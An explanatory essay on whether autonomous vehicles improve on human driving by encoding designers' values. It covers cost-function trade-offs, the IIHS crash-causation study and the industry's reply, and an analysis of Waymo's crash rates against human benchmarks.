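# Should autonomous vehicles make drivers' decisions, and does encoding their designers' values improve outcomes?

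## The argument and what it assumes

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions, with no human supervising. Waymo offered the first driverless taxi rides in 2020, and its cars had covered 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The software makes decisions that a driver would otherwise make, such as how fast to go, how much room to leave and when to bend a rule. The people who build the cars determine in advance how it will make them. One argument for AVs is that this improves on human driving, because designers can work out beforehand what matters on a road and have the car stick to it, which drivers often fail to do.

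A driver who comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road glances at the oncoming lane, guesses how steady the rider is, feels some pressure from the car behind, and either hangs back or pulls out. The gap she leaves might change from day to day, depending on her habits, her mood and whether her phone has just buzzed. Software in the same situation estimates where the cyclist is and where he may go, scores several possible paths, and picks the one with the best score. Months earlier, somebody decided how a metre of clearance compares with ten seconds of delay, perhaps without putting it that way. That decision is a value choice, meaning a design decision that trades one good against another, or one person's risk against another's.

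### Who is driving

Many cars that steer themselves are not AVs. SAE International, a standards body, ranks driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 0 the human does everything. Levels 1 and 2 count as driver assistance. The software handles either steering or speed at level 1 and both at level 2, while a human watches the road and remains responsible. At level 3 the software also monitors the road, but it can prompt the human to take over. Mercedes-Benz sold a level 3 system for motorway traffic jams, at up to 40 mph, and withdrew it in January 2026. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's taxis, need no human within set places and conditions. Level 5 cars would need no human anywhere, in any conditions, and no company had reached that level by late 2025.

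A known weakness of the middle levels is that people stop watching software that nearly always works. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, say a person needs two seconds or more, and possibly over thirty, to regain awareness of the road. Joshua Brown's death in Florida in 2016 shows how far supervision can lapse. The social scientist Jack Stilgoe recounts the investigation in *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Brown was responsible for the driving, but his hands were off the wheel for 37 of the 37 and a half minutes his Tesla spent on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance software. He touched the wheel eight times, in response to warnings, before the car hit a lorry at 74 mph. The argument about designers' values applies most clearly at levels 4 and 5, where the outcome doesn't also depend on a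 half-attentive human.

### From sensors to steering

Driving software traditionally splits the job into sensing, prediction and planning. The sensing software turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead, moving at 15 km/h, half a metre from the kerb. The prediction software then assigns probabilities to what each object might do next. The cyclist will probably hold his line, but he may swerve round a drain cover, and he might even turn across the road without signalling. The planner, which chooses the car's path and speed, tests the available manoeuvres against these possibilities. The software repeats all three steps many times during a single overtake, so passing the cyclist involves a series of small decisions, and the planner can still back out halfway.

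Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, expects AVs to rest on a piece of mathematics called a partially observed Markov decision process. The world is in some state that the car cannot fully see. A parked van may hide a second cyclist, and sensor readings are already slightly stale by the time the software has processed them. So the software keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state the world might be in. A policy is a rule that links beliefs to actions. Designers supply a reward for good results or a cost for bad ones, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total

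E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Sitting behind the cyclist scores badly at once, but it may lead to a state in which the oncoming lane is empty, so a planner that looks far enough ahead will sometimes wait. Exact solutions are often out of reach for problems as messy as traffic. Engineers approximate, and as Roff points out, the guarantee of getting the best action then disappears.

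Some companies now train a single large network to handle the entire driving task. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that these "end-to-end" systems add risk because even the best AI models hallucinate and a car can't retry after a mistake. He was talking about his competitors, so his claim warrants some skepticism. Waymo (2026) describes its own design as combining fast sensor processing for moment-to-moment control with a slower vision-language model, trained on images and text, that reasons about unusual scenes.

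### Where values get in

Designers encode their values most visibly in written rules. Engineers can program a planner to stop completely at stop signs, never exceed the speed limit, or keep a minimum distance from bicycles. But these rules can conflict. On a narrow road, the car may have to cross a solid centre line to give a cyclist enough room, so someone has to decide which rule takes priority.

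Cost and reward functions are the formulas that score possible actions or outcomes, so that the software prefers some to others. A toy version shows how much a single number can carry. Suppose the planner can wait behind the cyclist for 20 seconds or squeeze past now, with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting him (the figures are invented), and suppose the formula is

cost = seconds of delay + w × probability of a collision

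If waiting behind a cyclist takes 20 seconds and passing carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist, the car waits only if w, the weight it gives a collision in seconds of delay, is above 20 million. Whoever sets w therefore decides how much of other people's time to treat as equivalent to hitting a cyclist. Twenty million seconds is about 230 days. With w set just below that, a fleet that makes a million such passes saves its passengers about 230 days in total and can expect to hit one cyclist. Human drivers who squeeze past make the same sort of trade-off, but neither they nor anyone else sees a number for it.

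Values also enter the software through the human driving it learns from. Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, mention a car from the chip company NVIDIA that drove on its own after training on 72 hours of human driving. Engineers don't need to specify how much room such a car gives a cyclist, because the network learns the distance from the recorded drivers. Etzioni and Etzioni warn that this training teaches a car what is common, which may include speeding and tailgating, rather than what is ethical.

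Designers who train software this way no longer choose each behaviour, but they still choose whose driving goes into the training set, which examples to throw out, and which tests the software has to pass. The tests are extensive. Waymo (2026) reports that its software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, some of which start from a real event and continue with generated camera and lidar images of, for example, a car coming the wrong way down the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components that run on the same underlying AI model: a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests it, and a Critic that evaluates its performance. Sharing a model is efficient, but if that model misjudges how cyclists wobble, the simulated cyclists may wobble wrongly too, and the Critic may miss the error. Checks outside this system, above all on real roads, would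 then have to catch it.

### The argument, step by step

The popular form of the argument is short. An essay in the science magazine Cosmos sides with J. Storrs Hall, a writer on machine ethics, who treats the matter as engineering: build the car to have as few accidents as possible, compare it with what human drivers actually do, improve it and compare again. The car need only beat people, and the essay holds that safety programming would eliminate the risks of drunk, exhausted and texting drivers. Spelled out, with designers' values put in, the reasoning runs:

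1. Average drivers often act against values that they themselves hold.
2. Designers can choose calmly, in advance, which values a car will follow.
3. Software applies that choice every time.
4. So outcomes on the road improve when software drives.

There is decent evidence that drivers fall short of their own standards. For the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *2025 Traffic Safety Culture Index*, Zhang and Steinbach (2026) surveyed 2,699 American drivers. About 93% called texting or emailing at the wheel very or extremely dangerous, but 28% admitted to sending a text or email while driving. Even if all of the other 7% were among them, at least 21% of drivers did something they themselves call very or extremely dangerous. The same calculation for drowsy driving (95% and 20%) gives at least 15%.

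It doesn't work for everything. Drinking and driving also worried 93% of the sample, but only 7% had done it in the past month, and those could all be people who see little wrong with it. Speeding fits the argument worst. About half of the drivers had recently gone 15 mph over the limit on a freeway, and speeding drew the least social disapproval of any unsafe behaviour in the survey. Many of these drivers may be acting on their values perfectly well. A car that keeps strictly to the limit would be overruling them, which may be justified but needs a different defence from helping them do what they already think right. (All of this is self-reported, so bad habits are probably more common than the figures suggest. In the same survey 78% of drivers thought they drove more safely than others and 1% thought they drove less safely.)

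The claim about designers is true but incomplete. An engineer with six months is in a better position to think about cyclists than a driver with two seconds. But that time also allows a marketing department to influence the decision, and a calm choice can still favour the paying passenger. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, holds that designers bear more responsibility for bad outcomes because they have time to get things right.

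Consistency helps only when the choice was good and the software can carry it out. Sparrow and Howard observe that all the cars running one program effectively have the same driver. If that driver leaves cyclists plenty of room, every cyclist in the city benefits. But the same consistency makes fleet-wide errors possible. If the software misreads a certain kind of trailer, every car running it can repeat the mistake, whereas a human driver's blind spots mostly affect only that person's driving.

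### Would human driving become wrong?

Sparrow and Howard take the argument much further than most engineers do, concluding that the law should ban human driving once AVs are safer than people. They reason that people may risk their own lives but have a far weaker right to impose risks on others who never agreed to them. Society tolerates the danger of cars because it seems necessary for getting about. Once an AV can make the same journey with less danger to third parties, a person who drives adds unnecessary risk, much as a drunk driver does now. Sparrow and Howard therefore call human drivers in such a future the moral equivalent of drunk robots. By the same reasoning, they think selling AVs is unethical until the vehicles are safer than people.

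Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to curb human driving before legislation does. Someone injured by a human driver might sue the driver for negligently switching off a safer system, or sue the manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. Sparrow and Howard think a ban would most plausibly begin with new cars, or with manual driving on public roads in cars that can drive themselves, because owners keep their cars for about a decade and some love driving.

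Much of the argument depends on what "safer than people" means. A small group of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths, so an AV could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than most drivers. A careful driver who switched to it would then take on more risk so that other people faced less. Sparrow and Howard grant that a Kantian, who holds that each person is owed consideration as an individual, could object to AVs on that ground. They answer that governments should count total lives in public health, and that engineers who can build an AV safer than the average driver will soon build one safer than the best driver. The second answer was a forecast and needs to be checked against crash data.

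Requiring people to use AVs would also limit their freedom to drive. Some liberal philosophers hold that the state may forbid only conduct that wrongs somebody, and they doubt that every avoidable risk does. A man who drives across town for supper when he could have stayed in exposes pedestrians to a small risk for his own pleasure, but hardly anyone thinks he wrongs them. If that is right, declining to use a safer AV doesn't necessarily wrong them either, as long as the added risk is small. But that added risk grows as AVs get safer. In *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, Kranak (2020) first tries to derive a right to drive from less disputed rights such as freedom of movement, and fails. He has more success when he weighs consequences, including the harm that manual driving does to others, but a right based on consequences can lapse when they change. *Designing Driving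 Automation for Human Autonomy* lists the power to determine one's own driving tasks as one of three dimensions of human autonomy that automation affects, so even a voluntary switch to AVs involves some loss of autonomy.

These points bear on whether the state may compel people to use AVs, but they don't refute the four-step argument. One can think that software drives better than people and still let people drive themselves.

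### Does a car need ethics of its own?

Etzioni and Etzioni think much of the debate starts from a confusion about the word "autonomous". A person is autonomous in the sense that she can refuse an order on moral grounds. A driverless car varies its methods in pursuit of goals that people gave it, and if it starts to tailgate, its makers can reprogram it without wronging it. So the car isn't a moral agent and doesn't need a moral philosophy. The law already settles many of the questions, such as whether cars must stop at stop signs. They think the owner should decide what the law leaves open, through an "ethics bot", a program that infers her preferences from records of her behaviour (she buys recycled paper, she drives a Prius) and sets the car accordingly. They would use it to set how far a car keeps from pedestrians beyond the legal minimum, and presumably from cyclists too. For very rare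 dilemmas, such as the hypothetical case of a car that must hit a child or swerve into a tunnel wall, they would let the software choose at random and have insurance compensate the injured.

Two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University appeared to take the opposite view in a summer 2018 reply to Stilgoe in Issues in Science and Technology's *How Driverless Cars Think*. They argued that technology is not value-neutral because it encodes developers' decisions, such as what counts as success at driving. If everyone else on a road is speeding, for example, a developer can build an AV to drive as safely as possible, which may mean breaking the limit to keep up, or to obey the law, which may mean holding up traffic. It can't always do both. They consider either priority, or a balance between the two, defensible, but the developer has to choose. They want public debate about the values AVs embody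 and about what developers should have to disclose.

Both positions can be true, because one concerns what a car is and the other where its behaviour comes from. A speed bump has no ethics, but its height reflects somebody's judgement about how much discomfort drivers should accept to protect children crossing the street, and residents who dislike that judgement complain to the council. Roff makes the same distinction when she finds it absurd to assign a car a duty not to kill, but sensible to question the engineers who chose its objectives.

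Disagreement remains about how much the law and car owners leave for those engineers to decide. The Carnegie Mellon philosophers have the better case. A traffic code may require a car to pass a cyclist safely, but it doesn't set the weight w in a cost function. Most owners won't set it either. Etzioni and Etzioni themselves cite research showing that most people leave settings at the default, which the designer chooses, and a passenger in a driverless taxi doesn't own the car.

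### Six conditions

The argument starts from the claim that software applies the designers' choice every time and concludes that outcomes improve. That conclusion follows only if six further assumptions hold.

1. **The chosen values are better than the ones average drivers act on.** The comparison is with conduct. Most drivers disapprove of texting at the wheel, so a designer beats them there simply by building a machine that doesn't text. On speed, or on the gap to leave a cyclist, the designer has to get the trade-off right.

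2. **The software carries them out.** A planner may contain a generous rule about cyclists and still pass too close because its sensors put the rider in the wrong place, or because its engineers had to approximate. Learned behaviour may never have matched the intention at all.

3. **New machine errors do not cancel the gain.** Software doesn't drink or doze, but it can fail in ways that people rarely do. Roff notes that nothing guarantees how a learning system will act when it meets something completely novel.

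4. **The benchmark is fair.** A benchmark is the human crash rate, or the model of a human driver, with which an AV is compared. The average driver, meaning the crash rate of all human driving in an area, includes the drunk and the distracted. A careful and competent driver, who is sober, attentive and skilled, is harder to beat. Roads and weather have to match as well: the Carnegie Mellon philosophers in Issues in Science and Technology reject approval standards based on accident-free miles unless the test conditions roughly mirror those in which the cars will later drive.

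5. **Somebody finds the mistakes and corrects them.** After Brown's crash, Stilgoe reports, federal investigators had enough data to establish that the car had failed to detect the lorry, and too little to say why. A company that can't explain an error may struggle to fix it, and one that keeps its data to itself leaves outsiders unable to tell whether it has.

6. **The gain does not come from moving risk onto other people.** Total deaths can fall while one group's danger rises. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, once told a journalist that Autopilot, if every car had it, would have saved about half of the million-odd people who die on the world's roads each year. Stilgoe objects that such arithmetic leaves out how unevenly technologies spread their risks and benefits. Risk distribution is the term for how the danger that remains is divided among passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and others,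 and a fleet could improve its passengers' safety record by braking less sharply for people on bicycles.

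## A study of 5,000 crashes: how many would better sensing prevent?

An AV can watch every direction at once, and it doesn't drink or doze, whatever values its designers hold. *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby, 2020) estimates how many crashes these advantages would prevent. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. It considered cars that see better than people and never become incapacitated, but otherwise make the mistakes people make. Such cars might prevent about a third of crashes. Most of the rest involve decisions about speed, distance and traffic law, which somebody has to program into an AV.

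### Where the crashes came from

The crash data came from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), its report to Congress, describes the method. Researchers listened to police and ambulance radio and tried to reach each crash before it was cleared. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and recorded at least 600 details. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, someone had called an ambulance, the police were still there when researchers arrived, and at least one car or other light passenger vehicle needed towing.

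NHTSA drew the sample in stages, choosing areas of the country, then times of day, then days of the week, then individual crashes. It weighted each crash by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a crash with a one-in-400 chance counts as 400 crashes. The 5,471 crashes, from July 2005 to December 2007, represent about 2.19 million nationally.

### Five kinds of error

Mueller and colleagues reviewed the case files and sorted the drivers' errors into five categories. The examples below come from IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) and from NHTSA's cases.

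- Sensing and perceiving: the driver is distracted, can't see properly, or recognises a hazard too late.
- Predicting: the driver misjudges a gap or another person's next move. One woman turned left at night across the path of an oncoming Honda because she thought she had time.
- Planning and deciding: the driver goes too fast for the conditions, follows too closely or makes an illegal manoeuvre.
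- Execution and performance: the driver picks the wrong evasive action, or overcorrects and loses control.
- Incapacitation: the driver is drunk, drugged, ill or asleep.

One crash can involve several of these. A 22-year-old woman was driving an SUV along a wet expressway after spending 14 of the previous 24 hours in airports and on planes. The SUV began to spin on a curve, and she steered against the spin but couldn't stop it, and the SUV rolled over. The factors NHTSA's researchers listed included fatigue, inattention, a performance error and driving too fast for the conditions.

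### One hundred crashes

IIHS's *Status Report* (2020) has a chart that splits the crashes into groups without overlap. For every 100 crashes, the numbers are:

| Group | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Sensing and perceiving errors only | 23 |
| Incapacitation, with or without other errors | 10 |
| Predicting, planning or execution errors, with or without sensing errors | 61 |
| Unknown | 4 |
| Vehicle failure | 2 |

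Cars that saw perfectly and never became incapacitated would prevent the first 33.

Planning and deciding errors contributed to 41 of the 100 crashes, execution errors to 23 and predicting errors to 17. These are shares of all crashes, but they describe only the crashes that remain after the first 33 have gone. They add up to 81, although only 61 crashes are left to share them, because many of those crashes involved more than one kind of error. Mueller (2022), in *Challenging common assumptions around autonomous vehicles to maximize safety*, breaks down the 41 further. Speeding figured in 23 crashes, illegal manoeuvres in 15, following too closely in 3 and other aggressive driving in 3. Those parts overlap as well, since they add up to 44. (The number 23 turns up three times here, for sensing errors alone, for execution errors and for speeding. That is a coincidence.)

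In 20 of the 61 crashes, the driver predicted or steered badly without any recorded planning error. Those are mostly failures of skill. The other 41 resulted at least partly from how the driver had decided to drive.

The strict counting rule lowers the preventable share. Suppose a driver follows too closely and glances at the radio just as the car ahead brakes. That crash involves both a sensing error and a planning error, so Mueller and colleagues leave it among the 61. But software that never looks away might have braked in time, even from the same distance. So better sensing might prevent more than a third of crashes, even if the car followed others as closely as human drivers do.

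### Safety against the rider's hurry

Drivers usually speed on purpose, and Mueller and colleagues treat speeding as a reflection of driver preferences. A passenger who is late for work will still want to get there quickly when software is driving. Speeding was common among the drivers Zhang and Steinbach surveyed, and these are the people AV companies hope to carry. A designer who let them travel at the speeds they choose for themselves would reintroduce a factor that contributed to nearly a quarter of the crashes. IIHS therefore concludes that designers must put safety ahead of riders' preferences wherever the two conflict.

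Obeying the speed limit would not be enough. Mueller describes a Toyota Camry that went round a downhill bend in the rain at close to the 40 mph limit. It hit standing water about 6 mm deep, slid across the opposite lane and struck a utility pole. The researchers recorded that its rear tyres had no tread left and that the driver was going too fast for the conditions. A car programmed to treat 40 mph as acceptable on that bend might have crashed too.

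So a designer has to decide how far below the limit to drive when the road is wet. IIHS wants AVs to go more slowly than human drivers do where there are many pedestrians or visibility is poor. Each rule makes passengers' trips longer, and nearly all the trips it affects would have ended safely anyway. The weight w in the cyclist example sets the same trade-off.

### The industry's reply

Partners for Automated Vehicle Education (PAVE), a coalition of companies, nonprofits and academic institutions, objected on the day the study came out. In PAVE's *Statement on IIHS Study and Potential of AVs to Prevent Road Deaths* (2020), the coalition pointed out that developers can program cars never to speed or break traffic laws. It added the crashes that involved those behaviours to IIHS's own total:

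IIHS: 24 + 10 = 34%

PAVE: 24 + 10 + 23 + 15 = 72%

The first number is 24 because IIHS initially put sensing errors at 24%, as Land Line's *Study claims AVs will prevent only 33% of crashes; stakeholders dissent* reports. The published paper has 23%, which is why both 33% and 34% are cited.

Both estimates therefore rest on the same crashes and categories. They differ by 38 points because IIHS assumed designers would choose to have AVs decide as people do, while PAVE assumed they would choose to have AVs never speed or break the law.

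PAVE thought the first assumption absurd. In a blog post that Land Line quotes, it compared the IIHS result to saying "that a marble won't roll very far if it's not round". IIHS used one AV crash as an example, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and PAVE dismissed it as an outlier. PAVE also wrote that no AV developer had hinted at letting speed override safety, though Tesla's driver-assistance software has a setting that allows speeding.

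PAVE's sum is slightly too high. A driver who speeds through a red light may appear under both speeding and illegal manoeuvres, so adding 23 and 15 can count the same crash twice. And if "speeding" includes drivers like the woman in the Camry, as it seems to, a car that only keeps to the speed limit won't prevent all 23.

The 72% figure could also be too low because it excludes any benefit from better steering and braking, where PAVE expects AVs to have a large advantage. Templeton, in *IIHS is wrong in claim that only 1/3rd of crashes can be prevented*, first published by Forbes, argues that planning and execution are the easiest parts of driving for a machine because developers can rehearse dangerous situations in simulators millions of times a day. He thinks prediction is the hard part because people are better than machines at guessing what other people will do.

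PAVE's complaint about the coverage was fair. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2020) opened with the claim that self-driving cars "could likely only prevent a third" of US crashes, without the condition that makes the number meaningful. (PAVE itself wrongly described the figure as a share of road deaths. The study counted crashes, and fewer than 1% of the drivers in the NHTSA sample died.) But PAVE's only support for its own assumption was what its members had told it about their culture, goals and practices. Those members sell rides or cars to people who like to go fast. Their assurance may well be sincere, but it's a promise about future design decisions, and outsiders would need some way to check it.

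The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest. Neither thinks AVs should speed, and both attribute a large share of the possible gain to not speeding. This partly supports the argument for encoding designers' values, because it shows how much a good choice could achieve, but it isn't evidence that companies will make that choice.

### What "94% human error" means

Much of the optimism about AVs rests on the claim that human error causes 94% of crashes. That figure comes from the same survey. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015) attributes the "critical reason" to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, with 2% unknown. The critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that made the crash imminent, and is often the last failure in a chain. NHTSA warns readers not to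 treat it as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

Choosing one reason per crash takes judgement, as NHTSA admits. Researchers attributed the Camry's crash to the vehicle because its tyres were bald. In another case, a pickup with almost no tread on its rear tyres spun while overtaking in heavy rain, and they attributed the crash to the driver for going too fast. Both crashes involved worn tyres, a wet road and too much speed, but only the pickup's counts towards the 94%. The researchers also inspected the vehicles mainly from the outside, so they could have missed faults in the brakes or steering.

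The warning has been repeated less often than the number. Braun and Randell (2020), in *Futuramas of the present*, describe how road-safety research constructed the figure of more than 90%, and how it came to be accepted as fact and became central to the case for AVs. *Multiple vehicle cooperation and collision avoidance in automated vehicles*, a survey of the technology, turns the figure into a claim that autonomous systems are there to prevent 94% of accidents from driver error.

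That doesn't follow, because people did all the driving in 2005, so the last mistake before a crash was nearly always going to be a person's. Software that replaces the driver still has to judge the gap before a left turn. In the IIHS breakdown, the 33 crashes from poor sensing and incapacitation and the 61 from other driver errors also add up to 94. To prevent all of them, AVs would have to avoid all five kinds of error without introducing any of their own.

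A car might also be able to prevent some of the remaining crashes. In one NHTSA case, a driver went straight through a junction because leaves completely covered the stop sign. Self-driving software might have stopped if it had a good map. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues expect AVs to eliminate many crashes by impaired, distracted or reckless drivers, but consider it unclear how many crashes AVs can avoid when no driver is directly responsible.

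### How far the numbers reach

The survey ended six months after the first iPhone went on sale, so distraction may well account for more crashes now. But according to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, forward-collision warning combined with automatic braking cuts rear-end crashes in half, and many of those crashes presumably began with a driver not looking. It is hard to say which effect is larger. The survey also left out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m., when a larger share of drivers are drunk or sleepy, so the 10% figure for incapacitation is probably too low for a full day.

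Mueller and colleagues also assumed that every vehicle on the road was an AV, with perfect sensors and systems that never malfunction. On a road shared with human drivers, people would still hit AVs, however well the AVs drove. Keeping to the speed limit is also simpler when every other car does the same. Among speeding humans, an AV has to choose between matching the traffic and obeying the law, as the Carnegie Mellon philosophers described.

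The survey doesn't cover the new errors that machines would make. The National Academies' *Driverless motor vehicles not yet ready for prime time* warns of such errors by citing aviation, where automation has failed outright and has met situations its designers never anticipated. Templeton expects computers to crash cars through one very bad error, whereas people often combine several small ones. The survey can't show how often that would happen, because it includes only the crashes people had, not the ones they avoided. Counting the crashes of real AVs captures both the errors they avoid and the errors they add. IIHS has since done such a count. According to the Governors Highway Safety Association's statement *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026), Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

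## Waymo's crash record against human drivers

IIHS's 68% figure covers driverless Waymo taxis in four cities between 2021 and 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes of the kind people report to the police in about 50 million miles. Human drivers, at their usual crash rate, would have had about 203 over the same distance. Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show a larger gap. The gap looks real, but the comparison is with the average driver, and careful drivers crash less often.

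### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies that run automated cars to report their crashes. Until the agency changed the rules in June 2025, almost any contact counted. One company reported a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers don't report scrapes like that to the police, and they often don't report more serious crashes either. So Teoh and colleagues couldn't simply compare the automated cars' reported crashes per mile with police records of human drivers' crashes.

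The analysis started with 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies often file several reports on one crash, and General Motors duplicated every report from Cruise, the robotaxi company it owned. Removing the duplicates left 977 incidents. The analysis then excluded 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened when the automation wasn't driving, or weren't crashes (in some, the arm of a parking gate came down on the car). It also excluded two with no usable description, which left 736.

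The researchers then read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash, ignoring the expensive sensors and the company name. They answered yes if an airbag had gone off, and leaned towards no if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they didn't. They answered yes for 80 crashes, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They kept the maybes, which makes the AVs look worse, leaving 159 of the 736 crashes, or 22%.

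Waymo's cars were in 89 of those crashes, Cruise's were in 50, and cars from Zoox and other companies were in 20. A human was supervising the Waymo car in 25 of the 89 crashes, and the other 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

### 64 crashes where people would have had 203

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which came to 49.957 million miles over the period. That makes 1.28 crashes per million miles. For comparison, Teoh and colleagues took police records from the same urban areas, leaving out freeways because Waymo's driverless cars didn't yet use them. Human drivers had 901,525 crash involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. So:

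expected crashes at the human rate = 4.06 × 49.957 ≈ 203

ratio = 64 ÷ 203 ≈ 0.32

Some of that difference could be luck. If crashes happen independently of one another, a count of N typically varies by about √N, which is 8 for a count of 64. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times that far on each side:

64 ± 1.96 × 8 ≈ 48 to 80 crashes, or 0.24 to 0.39 of the human rate

Doing the same sum with logarithms, which suits ratios better, gives the 0.25 to 0.40 that Teoh and colleagues report. Waymo's cars therefore had between 60% and 75% fewer crashes, if the comparison is fair. (The interval covers only chance.)

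The results differ by city:

| City | Miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, but that difference is almost entirely noise. Waymo had 2 crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate, and one fewer would have made its rate 48% lower. The San Francisco result deserves more attention. Waymo had 25 crashes there, compared with 38 expected at the human rate, and the 95% interval runs from 56% lower to only 4% lower.

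Adjusting for where Waymo drove barely changes the result. Nearly a third of its miles were in San Francisco, which has the lowest recorded human crash rate of the four cities, compared with only an eighth of the human miles. Calculating expected crashes city by city gives 192 instead of 203, and a reduction of 67%.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes its own comparison on a regularly updated web page. The latest release, still current in late November 2026, covers 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June. (Axios's figure of 200 million in August must have been approximate.) Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off.

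Very few crashes lie behind the 95%. Waymo gives the reduction more exactly as 94.82%, and also as 55 fewer crashes. From those two numbers:

expected = 55 ÷ 0.9482 ≈ 58

observed = 58 − 55 = 3

The city figures are consistent with one such crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. An exact 95% interval for a count of 3 is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and lists cases as "unknown" until it has the report. If two unknown cases turned out to be serious, the estimated reduction would fall from 95% to 91%.

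The figure for all injuries is firmer. The same calculation gives about 183 crashes where Waymo's benchmark predicts 1,024.

Waymo builds that benchmark from police records in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. For both its own fleet and human drivers, it counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes. The average police-recorded crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing an AV fleet's crashed vehicles per mile with human crashes per mile would make the AVs look nearly twice as bad as they are.

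Two adjustments then raise the human rate. Waymo assumes that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without correcting for these, the benchmark would be about 696 injury crashes and the reduction would be 74%. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because dense streets have more crashes per mile.

These choices can matter a lot in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human injury rate at 6.71 crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains some of the gap, and geography probably explains much of the rest, since Teoh and colleagues' area includes Oakland and other places around the bay. If Waymo used the lower rate with its own 32% correction, its reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. Comparing similar streets is better in principle, but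 it makes much of the San Francisco result depend on a model that Waymo chose, even though Waymo has published the method in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the data.

### Could the comparison be unfair?

Around half of human drivers' crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). To allow for this, Teoh and colleagues counted only the Waymo crashes that they thought a person would have reported, which is a matter of judgement. They excluded 308 driverless crashes as too minor. Waymo's crash rate would match that of human drivers only if they were wrong about 139 of these, or nearly half.

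Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, but this check is less reassuring than they suggest. Police were involved in 16% of the noes, 42% of the maybes and 68% of the yeses. They conclude that they probably counted too many AV crashes, but those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they kept. If the same percentages hold for Waymo's driverless cars, counting by police involvement gives about 83 crashes and a reduction of 59%, which is smaller but still large. Police may well take more interest in a damaged robotaxi than in a damaged ordinary car.

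Waymo's cars also spend much of their time on slow streets. Nearly half of their crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, against 8% of human crashes. Slow streets may be easier to drive, which would favor Waymo in the comparison. Nobody has human mileage by speed limit for these cities, so Teoh and colleagues couldn't adjust for it beyond removing freeways. Waymo's weighting by location partly corrects for this, and the density of city streets biases the comparison against Waymo. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day. None of these cities gets much snow, so the results don't show how the cars would perform in a snowy winter.

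Empty cars complicate the injury figures. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers aboard. Empty cars can't explain the 68% figure, which counts crashes whether or not anyone was hurt, or the drop in crashes that set off airbags, because Waymo's airbags deploy in empty cars too.

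Robotaxis add traffic when they drive around empty. Based on Waymo's injury figures, a robotaxi could drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving it replaced before injury crashes increased. But if a passenger would otherwise have taken the train, the trip replaces no human driving, and any crash on it is an extra one.

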